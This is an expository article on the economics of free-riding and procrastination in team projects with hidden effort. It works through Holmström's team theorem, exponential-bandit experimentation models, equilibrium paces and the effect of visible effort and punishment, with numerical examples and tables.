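# Procrastination and free-riding in joint projects when effort is hidden

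## Hidden effort, shared rewards and learning from silence

Two researchers in different cities work on the same problem, which may have no solution. Each bears the burden of their own work and cannot see how many hours the other puts in. If either solves the problem, the solution appears at once in a shared online folder and both get full credit. Until then, neither sees anything in the folder. This example comes from *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), which surveys the economic theory of such situations. The standard model, set out in *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011), predicts that such teams work too little and too late.

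The trouble has two causes. First, the researchers share the reward but not the burden of each other's work, so each has a reason to rely on the other. Second, they learn from silence. The longer the folder stays empty, the less likely it is that a solution exists, but how much less likely depends on how hard both have worked, and each knows only their own effort. Economists call such work hidden effort, meaning that only the person or firm doing it can observe how much is done.

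### Free-riding when a team acts only once

The reward problem is easiest to see in a case with no uncertainty or delay. Suppose two people each choose an effort level once. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the team's income, and effort a costs the person who makes it a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The team optimum is the effort plan that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. Here, each person works until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens at a = 1. The team earns 2 and effort costs 1 in total, leaving a surplus of 1.

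If the two split the income equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort brings in, so each stops at a = 1/2. Income falls to 1, costs fall to 1/4, and the surplus is 3/4. This is free-riding, which means doing less because others' effort brings the same benefit without any work of one's own. With n members and equal shares, each works only 1/n. An unequal split does not help, since giving one person everything makes that person work fully and the other not at all, for a surplus of 1/2.

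Bengt Holmström, in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981, published 1982), proved that a cleverer payment rule cannot do better if it is budget-balanced, meaning that it always pays the members exactly what the team has produced. The theorem covers teams whose members care only about money and their own effort, and whose total output is the only thing anyone can observe.

Border (2004) points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the theorem, that a short version of the proof covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and so does not rule out a bonus for hitting a target. In that version, everyone works at the efficient level only if each member receives the whole of each extra unit of output, which is impossible for n people. The full proof starts from a small shortfall in output that any one member could have caused by slacking. Nobody can tell who did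 it, so the rule must cut every member's pay by enough to have deterred that member. At the team optimum, a member who causes a small shortfall saves effort worth about as much as the missing output, so total pay must fall by about n times the shortfall. But the team has lost only the shortfall itself, and a balanced budget does not allow total pay to fall by more than that.

The team can achieve efficiency if its members agree to give up the income when it falls short of a target. In the example, promise each person 0.9 if income reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If the other person works fully, working fully yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and working less yields zero at best, so the efficient plan is now an equilibrium. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, since one person alone would have to spend effort costing 2 to collect 0.9. Somebody outside the team has to keep the income when the target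 is missed, and Holmström saw this as a reason firms with separate owners have an advantage over partnerships. The theorem also assumes that members are indifferent to risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that when members dislike risk, a balanced budget can sometimes achieve efficiency through a contract that punishes all but one of them if output is low.

### A project that may be impossible

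Unlike Holmström's team, the two researchers do not know what their effort will produce, and they have months to find out. The usual model of their doubt comes from a problem about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", in which a gambler who does not know whether a machine pays must weigh the cost of playing it against what playing would teach them.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004, published 2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, gave several players copies of the same machine. If the machines are good, each pays out at random moments, at a rate proportional to the resources its player puts into it. Bad machines never pay, so one payout anywhere proves that all the machines are good. Players can also put resources into a safe alternative with a known return. Keller and colleagues had in mind health authorities trying a new drug that may be no better than a placebo,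 or oil companies exploring a new site. The model is called an "exponential bandit" because the waiting time before the first payout follows an exponential distribution if effort is constant.

Under the same assumption, success in a feasible joint project arrives at a rate equal to the total effort of everyone working on it, while an infeasible project never succeeds. One unit of effort is the amount a feasible project needs on average.

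Let p be the belief, the probability that a participant gives to the project being feasible, and suppose the team spends a small amount of effort x without success. A feasible project produces no success with probability 1 − x, and an infeasible one with probability 1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + (1 − p)]

The odds, p/(1 − p), are simpler to follow. They shrink by the factor 1 − x. Many small steps that add up to a total effort X multiply the odds by e^(−X), and taking logarithms gives

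log-odds after = log-odds before − X.

Without success, the log-odds of feasibility fall by exactly the total effort spent.

A team that starts at p = 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. After one unit of fruitless effort, the log-odds are −1, the odds are e^(−1) = 0.37, and the belief is 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. The belief falls to 0.12 after a second unit and 0.05 after a third. A team that starts at 0.9 is still at 0.77 after one unit and reaches even odds after about 2.2 units.

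The rule depends on total effort, regardless of who did the work or when, so one person's full unit has the same effect on the belief as two people's half-units. When effort is hidden, each participant must therefore combine their own effort, which they know, with a guess about everyone else's. Suppose each of the two researchers expects the other to spend half a unit, but one of them secretly does nothing. Both see the same empty folder. The honest one, who spent half a unit and thinks the team has spent a full one, moves from 0.5 to 0.27. The idle one knows that the team has spent only half a unit and moves to 0.38.

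Learning alone is enough to cause free-riding, even if nobody shares any rewards. In the slot-machine game, each player keeps their own winnings, and others' efforts matter only through what they reveal. Suppose that a good machine returns twice as much as the safe alternative, and that the players' discount rate equals the rate at which a good machine pays out when used full-time. Under the formula of Keller and colleagues, the threshold belief at which a lone player stops is then 1/3. A group of two that maximised its joint payoff would continue down to 1/4, and a group of ten down to 1/12, because each discovery would benefit more people. In the symmetric equilibrium, however, the threshold stays at 1/3 for any number of players. Starting from even odds, ten players together carry out 0.69 units of experimentation, while the team optimum is 2.40. They also slow down as they approach the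 threshold, and never quite reach it.

Players stop at 1/3 because one who went on alone below it would get nothing back from the others. Further silence would make the others more pessimistic, and a success would leave the pioneer with nothing more to learn from them. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, found that when results are public, the threshold stays at the lone player's level even if a mediator helps the players coordinate.

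### When silence is reassuring

So far the only informative event has been a success, so silence makes participants more pessimistic. Economists call this good-news learning. But many technologies work and may be dangerous, and the informative event is then a breakdown, a public failure that proves the danger. In this case, called bad-news learning, silence makes participants more optimistic.

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) uses the example of lithium-ion batteries in passenger aircraft. These batteries are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type, but nobody knew how often they would fail. After they were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

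The same arithmetic applies when the possible news is bad instead of good. Let q be the belief that the technology is dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous technology breaks down at a rate equal to its total use. From q = 0.5, one unit of use without a breakdown lowers q to 0.27, so the probability that the technology is safe rises to 0.73. If both kinds of news are possible, as in a version that Hörner and Skrzypacz worked out, silence is discouraging if good machines produce successes faster than bad ones produce breakdowns, and encouraging if the breakdowns come faster.

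The strategic results, however, are not mirror images. Under good-news learning, silence moves participants towards the belief at which they stop. Under bad-news learning, it moves them away from that belief, so a group that has begun to use the technology continues until there is a breakdown. A player who tries the risky technology at a discouraging belief and suffers no breakdown makes everyone slightly more confident and may lead others to try it. Keller and Rady found that players in a group are therefore always willing to experiment at more pessimistic beliefs than they would be alone. Free-riding still persists, because a player who can watch others take the risk has less reason to take it.

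### What participants affect and what they can see

In the slot-machine game, someone else's success pays me nothing, but I learn from it that my own machine is good. This is an informational externality, meaning that one participant's result changes only what another knows. In the joint project, a colleague's success pays me directly and ends the game, which is a payoff externality. The joint project also has an informational externality, because until someone succeeds, a colleague's fruitless effort affects whether I should continue.

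They also differ in what participants can observe. Actions can be visible or hidden, and so can results, which gives four cases.

If participants see both actions and results, as when health authorities pool their trial data, they all hold the same belief at every moment. Keller and colleagues solved this case.

If partners see each other's actions but not their results, they must infer the results from the actions. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, described two pharmaceutical firms working on related molecules. A rival that abandons its research reveals that it has found nothing, and a rival that persists may have found something. What a firm can infer depends on what its rival planned to do. It learns nothing from a rival that was always going to quit at once, or from one that was never going to quit. Each firm therefore has to form beliefs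 about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Rosenberg and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that quitting is final, and in 2016 Hörner and Skrzypacz still described the general case as largely unsolved. More recently, Renault, Solan and Vieille, in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, found that the equilibrium amount of experimentation is never lower when results are private than when they are public, and can exceed the socially optimal level.

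If participants cannot see each other's actions or results, they learn from each other only what they choose to share. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) studies a similar case, in which players must pay to exchange information.

In the remaining case, actions are hidden and results are public. Examples are the two researchers and firms that can see each other's profits but not their techniques. Bonatti and Hörner's 2011 model covers this case with good news. Their 2017 paper, *Learning to disagree in a game of experimentation*, covers it with bad news, and the participants in that model come to hold different beliefs.

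### Equilibrium, and postponement without weakness of will

Economists predict what such participants will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone has the same plan. In a Markov equilibrium, actions depend only on the current shared belief, so nobody punishes past conduct as such.

Both restrictions exclude some better outcomes when participants can watch each other. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which players take turns experimenting and do better as a group than in the symmetric one. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that without the Markov restriction players can sometimes reach the team optimum exactly, including in the bad-news case. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2022) presents this line of work in full. Hidden effort rules out most of these improvements,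 because participants cannot punish slacking they cannot see. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) presents a recent model with hidden effort and public success. Külpmann notes that participants learn nothing about each other's choices while the project lasts. There are therefore no threats whose credibility needs a separate check. The model also has many asymmetric equilibria, but Külpmann concentrates on the symmetric one because the team members are identical.

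In these models, "procrastination" means postponing effort in the hope that a teammate succeeds first. The participants are fully rational, so they don't procrastinate in the everyday sense of putting off what they meant to do today and regretting it later.

Suppose one of the two researchers starts the month at p = 0.5 and expects the other to spend one unit of effort before the month ends. If she waits, she has a 32% chance of collecting her reward without doing any work. In the other 68% of cases, her belief drops to 0.27, and she can use that information to decide whether to work on the problem. But by waiting she gives up the chance of an earlier success. A researcher working alone would gain nothing comparable by waiting, since she would neither succeed nor learn anything in the meantime.

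In Külpmann's model, where each increase in pace is harder than the last, effort rises just before the deadline even when everyone follows the schedule that is best for the team. Late effort alone is therefore not enough to identify this kind of procrastination, which also involves relying on somebody else's work. The other researcher can reason the same way, and if both wait, the month ends with the folder empty and nothing learned.

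## The project game: why teams work too little and too late

In Bonatti and Hörner's model in *Collaborating*, each team member chooses a pace of work at every moment until somebody succeeds. Bonatti and Hörner found that members slow down over time but never stop before the project succeeds, and that larger teams take longer to succeed. Hörner and Skrzypacz add that the model has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone's pace is more than zero but less than the maximum. A fairly short calculation gives both these results and the size of the effects.

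### The rules and two benchmarks

A team has n members, who all start with the same belief p₀ that the project is feasible. At every moment, each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and bears a cost of c per unit of effort. As before, a feasible project succeeds at a rate equal to the team's total effort. A success ends the game and gives every member a payoff of 1, regardless of who achieved it. Everyone discounts the future at rate r. Külpmann gives an equivalent description, in which the project needs an unknown and possibly infinite amount of work.

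The running example uses r = 0.1, c = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.5. A unit of time is the average time one person working at full effort would need to complete a feasible project. A reward loses about a tenth of its value if it comes one unit later. The effort needed to complete a feasible project costs, on average, a fifth of one member's reward, so the project is worth doing if it is feasible.

Over a short time dt, a researcher working alone who exerts effort u bears a cost of cu dt and succeeds with probability pu dt. Her expected gain is therefore (p − c)u dt, which is positive as long as p is above c. Working more slowly would reduce the value of her reward by delaying it, and wouldn't lower the cost of each unit of effort. She therefore works as hard as she can until her belief p falls to c, and then gives up.

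In the slot-machine game, the threshold belief is lower than this kind of calculation would suggest. A lone player keeps playing even after the immediate return no longer covers the cost, because they may discover a good machine and go on using it. The project game ends with success, so learning brings no such benefit. At a belief below c, more work loses money on average now, and if it fails, the project looks even less promising.

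With the example's numbers, her odds fall from 1 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This takes ln 4 = 1.39 units of effort and, at full pace, 1.39 units of time. Ochoa (2017) derives the same stopping rule for a person working alone in *Coordinating Experimentation*.

Her final belief must, on average, equal her starting belief of 0.5. She either succeeds and becomes certain that the project is feasible, or stops when her belief falls to 0.2. If S is her chance of success, then S × 1 + (1 − S) × 0.2 = 0.5, which gives S = 0.375.

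The other benchmark is the team optimum. A success is worth n to the team as a whole, so effort is worthwhile as long as np exceeds c, and the team should work at full speed until the belief p falls to c/n. In *Experimentation in organizations*, Moroni (2022) finds the same rule for a single task. Everyone works at full speed until the belief times the total payoff equals the cost of effort.

For two members, the threshold is 0.1. Together they should put in 2.20 units of effort, which takes 1.10 units of time and gives them a 0.444 chance of success. For five members, the threshold is 0.04 and the chance of success is 0.479. As in the slot-machine game, a larger team should persist longer when the prospects are doubtful. It should also finish sooner, because more people are working.

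### What a member gains by waiting

When team members each act in their own interest, their effort departs from the team's optimum in two ways. The first is the ordinary free-riding found in Holmström's teams. If a unit of effort costs c = 0.2, then at a belief of 0.15 it is worth 0.15 to the member who makes it and 0.30 to a team of two, so neither member makes it even though the team would gain. No one works at beliefs below c, however many others would benefit.

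This cannot explain why the members are slow when the project still looks promising. At a belief of 0.5, a unit of effort is worth 0.5 to the member who exerts it, more than double its cost. Each member would do the next piece of work if it were now or never. But they can wait, and a teammate may make it unnecessary in the meantime.

Suppose a researcher can do a small piece of work of size x either now or a moment dt later, and her teammates' total effort is U. The total amount of work is the same either way, so the project is just as likely to succeed in the end. Waiting delays the net gain from the piece, (p − c)x, which lowers her expected payoff by r(p − c)x dt. But with probability pU dt, a teammate succeeds in the meantime, and she collects her full reward without doing the piece, which saves her cx in effort. On average, waiting therefore saves her cpUx dt.

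In a team of two at p = 0.5, a member who waits loses 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03 per unit of work and time. If her teammate is working at full pace, waiting saves her 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, so she should wait. But her teammate can reason the same way, and if he does nothing, waiting saves her nothing and she should work. The loss and the saving are equal if he works at a pace of 0.3. She is then indifferent between working now and working a moment later, so she is willing to work at a pace of 0.3 herself, which makes him indifferent too.

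In general, the cost and the saving are equal when

r(p − c) = cpU, or U = r(1/c − 1/p).

This is how much the others must do between them to make one member indifferent. In a symmetric equilibrium there are n − 1 others and all of them work equally, so each member's effort is

u = r(1/c − 1/p) / (n − 1),

provided that this comes to no more than the maximum of 1. If it comes to more, everyone works flat out.

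In this formula, each member works at the pace that keeps teammates from either rushing or waiting. More patient teams therefore work more slowly. Effort is proportional to the discount rate r, because the only drawback of waiting is the delay. If the discount rate in the example were 0.2, each of the two researchers would start at 0.6, and if it were 0.01, each would start at 0.03. A team of very patient members does almost no work, even though a lone researcher with the same patience would work at maximum effort.

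The equilibrium also requires that neither researcher gain by secretly idling for a long stretch and catching up later. Suppose that one researcher does nothing for the first 1.8 units of time, while her colleague follows the equilibrium. He assumes that she has been working too, so his belief has fallen to 0.3. She knows that only half of the expected work was done, so her belief is still 0.40. He is now working at a pace of 0.17. At her higher belief, she would lose 0.020 by waiting and save only 0.013, so she should work at full effort until she has caught up. She already had a reason to resume work as soon as she fell behind. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe such deviations as self-correcting, since the shirker's greater optimism leads her to start working again.

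### How the work dwindles

As the belief falls towards c, the gain from any piece of work shrinks towards zero, and so does the loss from delaying it. Even a small chance that a teammate will succeed then makes waiting attractive, so team members will work only if their teammates' effort falls too.

The odds on feasibility, p/(1 − p), follow a simple path. They shrink at a rate equal to total effort, which in equilibrium is n/(n − 1) times r(1/c − 1/p). Since 1/p equals 1 plus 1 divided by the odds, this works out as

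odds at time t = c/(1 − c) + [starting odds − c/(1 − c)] × e^(−λt),

where

λ = [n/(n − 1)] × r(1 − c)/c.

The odds start at p₀/(1 − p₀) and approach c/(1 − c), the odds at which a lone researcher would give up. The gap shrinks at the constant proportional rate λ, so the odds never reach c/(1 − c).

In the example, the odds fall from 1 towards 0.25, and with two researchers the gap closes at a rate of 0.8. After one unit of time without success, their shared belief is 0.37 and each works at a pace of 0.23. After two units, the belief is 0.29 and the pace is 0.15. After five, the belief is 0.21 and the pace is 0.02, one fifteenth of its starting level. As Hörner and Skrzypacz put it, the belief tends to the point where members are just indifferent between working and not working, so effort fades without anyone announcing that the project is over.

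If success never comes, the team's total effort over all time is again 1.39 units, the same as for one person working alone, because both end at the same belief. Adding members therefore does not change the chance of success, which is 0.375 for a team of any size. In a team of two, each person does half the work, at most 0.69 units.

The work takes longer with two researchers. They need 3.8 units of time to complete nine tenths of it, while a lone researcher needs 1.25.

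Doubt about feasibility explains the decline in effort, but not the slow pace. If everyone knew the project was feasible, p would stay at 1, and each of the two researchers would work at a steady 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 until one succeeded. They would still rely on each other and work at less than half the pace that would be best for them both.

### Why a larger team is slower

Each member is indifferent about waiting when the others' combined effort is r(1/c − 1/p), however many others there are. The team's total effort is that amount plus one member's own share, which shrinks as the team grows. A team of two does 2 times that amount, a team of five does 1.25 times that amount, and a very large team does barely more than that amount.

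At the starting belief of 0.5, a lone researcher works at 1, two researchers work at 0.3 each (0.6 in total), and five work at 0.075 each (0.375 in total). The table compares the three cases over the life of the project. Payoffs are expected values at the start, discounted and net of the cost of effort.

| | One person | Team of two | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort at the start | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
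| Time until the belief reaches 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Average time to success, if it comes | 0.54 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Chance of success | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Chance of success at the team optimum | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.479 |
| Payoff per member | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.279 |
| Payoff per member at the team optimum | 0.155 | 0.282 | 0.391 |

In this example, the average time to success never rises above 2.5, however many members the team has. Half of the increase from expanding the team beyond two members has already occurred when it reaches about three or four.

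Members of the larger team are nevertheless better off, because success still brings each of them the full reward while the work is spread over more people. Nobody in the team of five would want to leave and work alone. But their payoff is 29% lower than it would be if all five worked at full effort for as long as it benefited the team, compared with 14% lower for a team of two.

Part of the loss comes from working too little and part from working too late. If the two researchers worked at full effort but still gave up at a belief of 0.2, each would receive 0.262. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the gap between 0.282 and 0.241, and working slowly accounts for the other 0.02. In a team of five, each member loses 0.062 from stopping early and 0.050 from working slowly.

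The team-size result holds only if the maximum pace does not bind. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, a reward would lose almost two thirds of its value in one unit of time. Two researchers would then work at full pace until their belief reached 0.25, taking half as long as one person would. Extra members speed up a team that is impatient enough to work at full pace, but they cause delay when members are patient enough to hold back in the hope that a teammate will succeed.

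### When one person does the work

So far, everyone in the team has followed the same plan. The game also has asymmetric equilibria, and some of them look very different.

Suppose that one researcher works at full effort until her belief reaches 0.2 and then gives up, while the other never works. She has no reason to change her plan, because she cannot rely on him and faces the same decision as someone working alone. He has no reason to start either. At a belief of 0.5, putting off a piece of work saves him 0.10 and loses him only 0.03, and waiting stays attractive until she gives up. By then, the project is no longer worth his effort.

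The idle researcher gets a payoff of 0.356, while the one who works gets 0.155, the same as she would get without a teammate. Their combined payoff of 0.511 is higher than the 0.482 they get when they share the work equally, because the one who works knows that nobody will help her and so doesn't wait. It is still below the optimum of 0.564. Each researcher would prefer that the other do the work, and the model doesn't determine which of them will.

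There are equilibria between these extremes. In a team of five, two members can work as they would in a team of two while the other three do nothing. Those three prefer to wait because the others' effort exceeds the level that would make them indifferent between working and waiting. The team then succeeds as quickly as a team of two would. Larger teams are therefore slower only if the extra members join in on equal terms.

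Team members can differ in their abilities or costs as well as in their roles. In a version of the paper presented in 2009, Bonatti and Hörner reported that projects are expected to take longer when agents are asymmetric and when there are more partners. The symmetric formula does not apply to asymmetric teams, because it assumes that the same amount of help from others makes every member indifferent.

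### Linear costs and a common prize

The exact indifference that produces the formula depends on effort having a linear cost, meaning that each unit is equally burdensome at any pace. A lone researcher then works at full speed or not at all, so an intermediate pace in a team can only come from the temptation to wait. If each extra unit of effort became more burdensome as the pace rose, as in Külpmann's model, even a lone researcher would spread the work out, and an intermediate pace would no longer be a sign of procrastination.

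The common prize matters more. In the model, each member gets a payoff of 1 regardless of team size, as researchers do if each receives full credit for a joint discovery. Suppose instead that the members split a single prize of 1 equally. In a team of two, each stands to gain 0.5, so nobody works at beliefs below 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Both start at a pace of 0.05, and the chance of success drops from 0.375 to 0.167. In a team of five, each stands to gain 0.2, which would barely cover the cost of effort even if the project were certain to be feasible, so at even odds nobody works. Members of a larger team are better off in the earlier example only because their rewards do not shrink as the team grows.

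The opposite change, paying more to whoever succeeds, can remove the problem. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, studied a closely related model in which researchers give up income from ordinary work when they spend time on a risky project. A breakthrough replaces that income for everyone. Wu showed that the team works efficiently if the person who made the breakthrough receives everything except what the others would have earned from ordinary work, which goes to them. If the others receive more, everybody free-rides. If they receive less, people work too much on failing projects because they fear that somebody else will succeed first. The same division works when effort is hidden.

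In Wu's model, neither equal shares nor a winner-takes-all prize achieves this. In the project game, one member's success does not harm the others, who merely stop working, so the same principle gives the whole prize to the person who succeeds. With two researchers the prize is 2, so each has a reason to work as long as 2p exceeds 0.2. They therefore work until the belief falls to 0.1, which is the team optimum. No one wants to wait, because if a teammate succeeds first, the others now get nothing.

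Hidden effort therefore need not lead to procrastination. But the remedy requires that the team can tell who succeeded, which may be difficult if a solution combines several people's ideas. It also works less well when some researchers achieve more than others with the same effort, because, as Wu notes, a single bonus can then be right only for the most productive.

Moroni reaches a related conclusion about firms in which a manager sees who completes each task and can pay that person a bonus. The manager still has to pay workers more than their effort alone would require, because they could otherwise gain by delaying. Moroni calls this extra pay "procrastination rents". With a single task, the rents fall as the manager hires more workers, since a worker who delays is more likely to lose the bonus to someone else. In a team that shares a prize, by contrast, having colleagues encourages delay.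 Moroni also finds that the manager would not have to pay any rents if everybody knew the tasks were feasible.

In Ochoa's model, two agents have separate projects, such as a more powerful computer and software that needs it, and each project is worth more if the other succeeds too. Neither agent can succeed on the other's behalf, so a partner's progress is a reason to work harder. Ochoa finds that the agents work more than they would if the projects were unconnected, but still less than would be best for them jointly. If they start out pessimistic enough, neither works at all, even when it would be best for both to work at full effort.

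The smooth decline in effort also depends on everyone hearing of a success as soon as it happens. *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles* (Gordon, Marlats and Ménager, 2021) studies a model in which agents learn of their own success immediately but of a partner's only after a fixed delay. An agent who has heard nothing therefore has to consider that a partner may have already solved the problem, which would make further work useless. In equilibrium, agents alternate between periods of maximal effort and periods of no effort, rather than winding down gradually.

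## Whether seeing teammates' effort would help

Making work visible, for example with shared timesheets, may not speed up a team that works slowly because nobody can see who is working. Bonatti and Hörner concluded that deadlines help with this problem but that better monitoring does not necessarily do so. In the running example of two researchers at even odds, visible effort can cut each researcher's starting pace from 0.3 to 0.08, because a shirker has reason to be optimistic and teammates who can see the shirking share that optimism.

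### What a secret shirker knows

Like the idle researcher described earlier, a member who secretly withholds effort is more optimistic about the project than his teammates are. His log-odds exceed theirs by the amount he withheld. Suppose a team started at even odds, and his teammates think the team has spent 1 unit of effort without success, but he withheld 0.3 of it. Their log-odds are −1, so they believe the probability that the project is good is 0.27. His log-odds are −0.7, so he believes it is 0.33.

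The gap lasts until he makes up the missing work. If he only goes back to the plan, his log-odds stay 0.3 above the others'. A member who secretly does extra work is likewise more pessimistic than the others. Beliefs differ only after somebody departs from the plan. In equilibrium nobody does, so everyone holds the same belief even though they can't see each other's effort.

When a team member shirks, his teammates don't know, so they don't react. They keep slowing down as if he had done his part, so shirking gets him no extra help.

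### How teammates reward visible shirking

If his teammates can see him idling, their belief is also 0.33, and more optimistic people work harder. Under the hidden-effort formula, each of two researchers works at a pace of 0.13 when the belief is 0.27 and 0.20 when it is 0.33, so one of them would raise the other's pace by more than half by openly withholding 0.3 units of effort. Hörner and Skrzypacz conclude that shirking is more attractive when teammates can see it, because it leads them to work harder later.

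The hidden-effort equilibrium breaks down when teammates can see each other's effort. Suppose both researchers keep to the hidden-effort pace at each belief. When effort was hidden, a little extra work at even odds was worth 0.20 per unit to the researcher doing it, exactly equal to its cost. Now it is worth only 0.14, because if it fails, her colleague also loses confidence and slows down. Both researchers would therefore rather do less.

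A member who has worked hard without success would therefore prefer that teammates not know. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) cite psychological research on group members who, with a similar motive, withhold information to get the others to work more.

### The equilibrium with visible effort

The method Hörner and Skrzypacz use for the slot-machine game also shows how far the pace falls in the project game. Suppose everyone sees everyone's effort and, as in a Markov equilibrium, each member's pace depends only on the shared belief p. Let V be the payoff a member expects at that belief, and V′ the rate at which V rises with p.

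A small piece of work of size x costs the member who does it cx. With probability px it succeeds, and she gets 1 instead of V, which is worth p(1 − V)x on average. Otherwise the shared belief falls by about p(1 − p)x, which lowers her expected payoff by p(1 − p)V′x. She is willing to work at an intermediate pace only if the benefit per unit of work equals the cost:

p(1 − V) − p(1 − p)V′ = c.

A teammate's work brings her the same benefit, c per unit, at no cost to her. If the others' total effort is U, she gains cU per unit of time even when she does nothing. In equilibrium, this gain must make up for what she loses by waiting for a payoff worth V, which is rV. So U = rV/c, and each of the n − 1 others works at

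u = rV / [c(n − 1)].

To find V, note that work stops being worthwhile at p = c, so V is zero there. The solution of the first equation is then

V = p − c − c(1 − p) ln[p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p))].

With r = 0.1, c = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the logarithm is ln 4 = 1.39, and V = 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.161. Each of two researchers works at a rate of 0.1 × 0.161/0.2 = 0.08. At this rate, a unit of work gains 0.42 from its chance of success but loses 0.22 because it will probably fail and lower everyone's belief. The net gain of 0.20 equals the cost of the work.

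The table compares the pace of each of the two researchers at different beliefs.

| Shared belief | Pace with hidden effort | Pace with visible effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

If everyone knows the project is feasible, seeing teammates' effort makes no difference, because no amount of fruitless work would discourage anyone. The effect of seeing it grows as the project becomes more doubtful. Suppose two researchers start out believing the project has a 0.5 chance of being feasible, and they have no success. Their belief takes about 13 units of time to fall to 0.3 if they can see each other's effort, compared with 1.8 if effort is hidden.

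They still do as much work in the end, and the belief still approaches 0.2, so the chance of success is unchanged. But success comes so much later that each researcher's expected payoff falls from 0.241 to 0.161, barely above the 0.155 of someone working alone.

The formula for V includes neither the discount rate nor the size of the team. A lone researcher would also get 0.161 if she didn't discount the future, so teammates' help only makes up for the loss from delay. In a team of five, each member starts at a pace of 0.02 when effort is visible, compared with 0.075 when it is hidden, and still expects 0.161.

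The slot-machine game of Keller and colleagues has much the same structure. Adding players also does not raise anyone's payoff at beliefs where players work at an intermediate pace in the symmetric equilibrium. Players who take turns do better. Keller and colleagues found that players who switch roles infinitely often can acquire nearly the efficient amount of information, though at an inefficient rate.

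### When teammates can punish a shirker

The calculation above assumes that members respond to shirking only by updating their beliefs. This Markov assumption excludes the most natural reason for watching teammates, which is to stop cooperating with anyone who slacks.

The assumption matters a lot in the slot-machine game. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, found that players free-ride in the symmetric Markov equilibrium when they do not discount the future, and that the equilibrium has the same form whether news is good, bad or mixed. Hörner and colleagues dropped the Markov restriction and asked how much of the inefficiency would remain.

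In the equilibria they constructed for most of the cases they studied, everyone normally experiments as long as the shared belief is above a low threshold. If one player stops too early, everyone else also stops, except at very optimistic beliefs. A public random draw later decides when cooperation resumes. The punishment falls on the whole group, since the players who withdraw also lose what they would have learned from each other.

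Such a threat achieves the team optimum if a player who shirks near the team's threshold would then give up too, whatever the others' latest results. One player's withdrawal then ends all experimentation, so each player compares the cost of their own experiment with the benefit of everybody's, as someone choosing for the whole team would. Whether this condition holds depends on how much a single piece of news can change the players' beliefs.

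If results arrive as a continuous, noisy stream, beliefs move by tiny amounts, and the condition holds. Hörner and colleagues proved that players can then get as close as they like to the team optimum if they can revise their choices often enough. A player who shirks for one interval of length Δ between revisions saves an amount proportional to Δ. Near the threshold, the player also loses some of the benefit of cooperation, and this loss shrinks no faster than Δ^(3/4), which is much larger than Δ when Δ is small. If Δ is 0.0001, Δ^(3/4) is 0.001, or ten times Δ.

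Occasional successes are harder to deal with, because one success can make a shirker optimistic enough to continue alone. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which a good machine pays out five times as often as a bad one. The team would do best to stop when its belief that the machine is good falls to 0.27. But a success at that point raises the belief to 0.65, well above the 0.455 at which a lone player would stop, so the other players can no longer stop the shirker by withdrawing. In the best equilibrium, the group stops at 0.40, which is still an improvement on the symmetric Markov equilibrium, where it stops at 0.45.

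The Markov threshold in this example is slightly below the lone player's because visible experiments can also encourage others when one success is not conclusive. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) showed that this encouragement effect occurs in every Markov equilibrium of such games.

The case closest to the joint project is the one in which a single success proves that the machines are good. Hörner and colleagues found that punishment can then make players experiment at nearly full intensity, but cannot make them continue below the lone player's threshold. A group at its threshold cannot punish a shirker, because after a success everyone would use the machine whatever anyone had done before, and without one the group was about to stop anyway. In the earlier example with ten players, the group would experiment no more in total than in the symmetric equilibrium, but would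 do so almost at once. Equilibria with infinitely many turns are also impossible, because players can switch only at fixed intervals and so eventually reach a last turn.

### Punishment when the reward is shared

In the game that Hörner and colleagues studied, one player's actions don't directly affect another's payoff, so a player whose companions withdraw loses only the chance to learn from them. In the joint project, she also loses the chance that their success will earn her the reward.

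This difference can strengthen a threat, but it can also weaken the remedy of making quitting final. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that this remedy makes the team optimum an equilibrium in the slot-machine game, because a player who has quit can no longer exploit the others' discovery. A researcher who quits the joint project can still benefit from her colleague's discovery. If she quits at even odds and her colleague carries on alone, her payoff is 0.356, the same as the idle researcher's in the asymmetric equilibrium and more than each would get at the team optimum.

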